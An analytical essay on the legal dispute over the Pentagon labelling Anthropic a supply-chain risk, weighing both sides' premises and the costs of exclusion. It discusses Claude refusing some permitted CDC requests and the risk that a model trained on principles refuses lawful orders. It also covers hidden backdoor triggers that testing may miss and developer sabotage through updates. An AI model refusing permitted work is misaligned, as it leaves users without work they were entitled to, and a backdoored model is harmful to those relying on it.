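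Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and therefore covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Otherwise, she warned, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

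On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind contradict the majority's dictionary reading. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In the meantime the exclusion under § 4713 stands.

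### The government's argument

The government's case needs five premises:

1. A company that trains a model influences what the model will refuse to do.
2. Anthropic has used this influence in ways that hindered government users, and it disagrees with the Pentagon about military uses.
3. The Pentagon needs new versions, and each one gives Anthropic another chance to change how Claude behaves.
4. Testing may not reveal the change.
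5. A model that failed during an operation could cost lives, so the Pentagon may act before it happens.

Anthropic accepts the first premise. It trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons.

The evidence for the second is thinner. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei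 told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and there is no record of Anthropic trying to stop it.

The government changed its position on the third premise. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach a model after delivery, and a week later Michael wrote only about the danger in updates, which is a better argument. The majority in Washington accepted this argument, reasoning that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber". An army that never updated its models would avoid the risk, but its AI would soon be out of date.

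The fourth premise is true, as the TrojAI contests showed, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic therefore differs from its replacement only in how much the Pentagon trusts it.

Governments can legitimately consider whether they trust a supplier when tests can't determine whether its model has been tampered with. But a supplier's open refusal is weak evidence of secret sabotage, because a company planning to sabotage its customer would do better to accept the contract and keep quiet.

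Honest refusals are a more reasonable worry. A model trained on broad principles might refuse a lawful order in an untested situation, and the developer's good intentions would not help the soldiers relying on it. This is a reliability problem, which an army can handle by testing the model in more situations or choosing a different one.

The fifth premise is sound, and judges are reluctant to second-guess it. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military AI during a war. Even Henderson joined that order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The premise justifies avoiding Claude in operations, but it doesn't by itself justify declaring Claude's maker a threat to national security.

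### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case also rests on five premises:

1. Congress wrote these laws to stop covert, hostile acts.
2. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon had worked under them since 2024.
3. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery.
4. The Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.
5. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying.

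The first argument is strong for § 3252, whose definition names an adversary. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". For § 4713, the argument's strength depends on how much the neighbouring words narrow the meaning of "manipulate", a question on which the appeals judges disagreed.

The second premise rests on undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its clearance and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million while the limits were in force. That undermines the idea that the limits were dangerous in themselves, though the Pentagon could reasonably have changed its mind as it came to rely on Claude for more important work.

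The third premise addresses the fear of a remote off switch, because a delivered Claude model is static and Anthropic can change it only by training and supplying a replacement. It doesn't address the concern about refusals, which Anthropic builds into the model before delivery. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic couldn't technically enforce the two disputed limits, whereas the majority in the Washington court stressed that it does build other restrictions into Claude.

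The fourth premise is true but offers less protection than it appears to, because the Pentagon's tests would probably miss a rare hidden trigger.

The fifth argument is Anthropic's best practical one. The government replied that refusing to buy from Anthropic would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. This is a real problem, since much of the Pentagon's access to Claude came through such companies. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to exclude a subcontractor. The majority in Washington accepted that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

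Neither side seems to have shown why a contract clause would not have been enough. The Pentagon could have required its contractors to deliver products without Claude, or with AI that had no such limits. A clause would have taken some work to enforce, but so does removing Claude under the designation. The main difference is that the Pentagon could have used a clause without calling Anthropic a national security risk.

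### Dependence without an attack

Nobody in the case has accused Anthropic of working for a foreign state. The Pentagon said it was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious changes, but it did not claim in the California case to have found any. The litigation therefore provides no evidence of how often hostile states attack AI suppliers or whether such attacks could reach a weapon, even though Anthropic's official label is the same one a company under Chinese control might receive.

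The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence that a military can come to depend on a supplier it doesn't control. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, yet allowed up to six months to remove Claude because it could not replace the model at once. Anthropic also decides how the next version behaves, and its contract ruled out two uses that the Pentagon insisted on keeping open.

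The government and Anthropic depended on each other. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government with that much influence over a supplier can usually get what it wants by bargaining.

An army can depend less on one AI supplier by keeping a second ready, but the second may object to the same uses. The army can also run an open model on its own machines. It could then retrain the model and would never need the developer's permission, but it would need its own engineers and would have to give up models available only from companies like Anthropic. It would also still be exposed to any backdoor already in the model's weights.

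### What an exclusion costs

Excluding a supplier makes sense only if the replacement is safer by enough to justify the cost of switching. Let p be the chance that the present supplier causes a serious failure, q the same chance for its replacement, L the loss from such a failure and C the cost of switching, including any lost capability. An exclusion is worthwhile when

(p − q) × L > C

Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion and switching suppliers would cost $20 million. If the present supplier has a 2% chance of causing the failure and the replacement has a 1% chance, switching prevents an expected loss of $10 million, which is less than the cost of switching. If the present supplier's chance is 5%, switching prevents an expected loss of $40 million and is worthwhile. Officials often discuss the present supplier's risk as if the replacement had none, but a new supplier's model can also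 contain flaws or refuse orders.

The government's concession about black-box models means that any difference between p and q for Claude comes from trust alone. C was probably high, since Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", though he also said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

Some of the harm falls on other companies. Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who might have to re-engineer products they had made with Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. The government later acknowledged that defence contractors may still use Claude in their commercial work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges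 to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The ban on Chinese AI also does harm, mostly to small companies that rely on free models. Longpre and colleagues counted slightly more downloads of new models from Chinese developers than from American ones in 2025, so a defence startup loses a large share of the free models it could otherwise use. But p − q is easier to defend here, because the Chinese government can give a Chinese company orders that it has no power to give an American one.

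The Pentagon also needs suppliers to admit what their models do badly. In his emails, Amodei defended the limits with a detailed account of how Claude behaves and fails. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about such risks. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other suppliers may accept every term and mention fewer weaknesses, and the Pentagon would then know less about the AI it was buying.

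Parts of the government seem to have found Anthropic's models too useful to give up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it.
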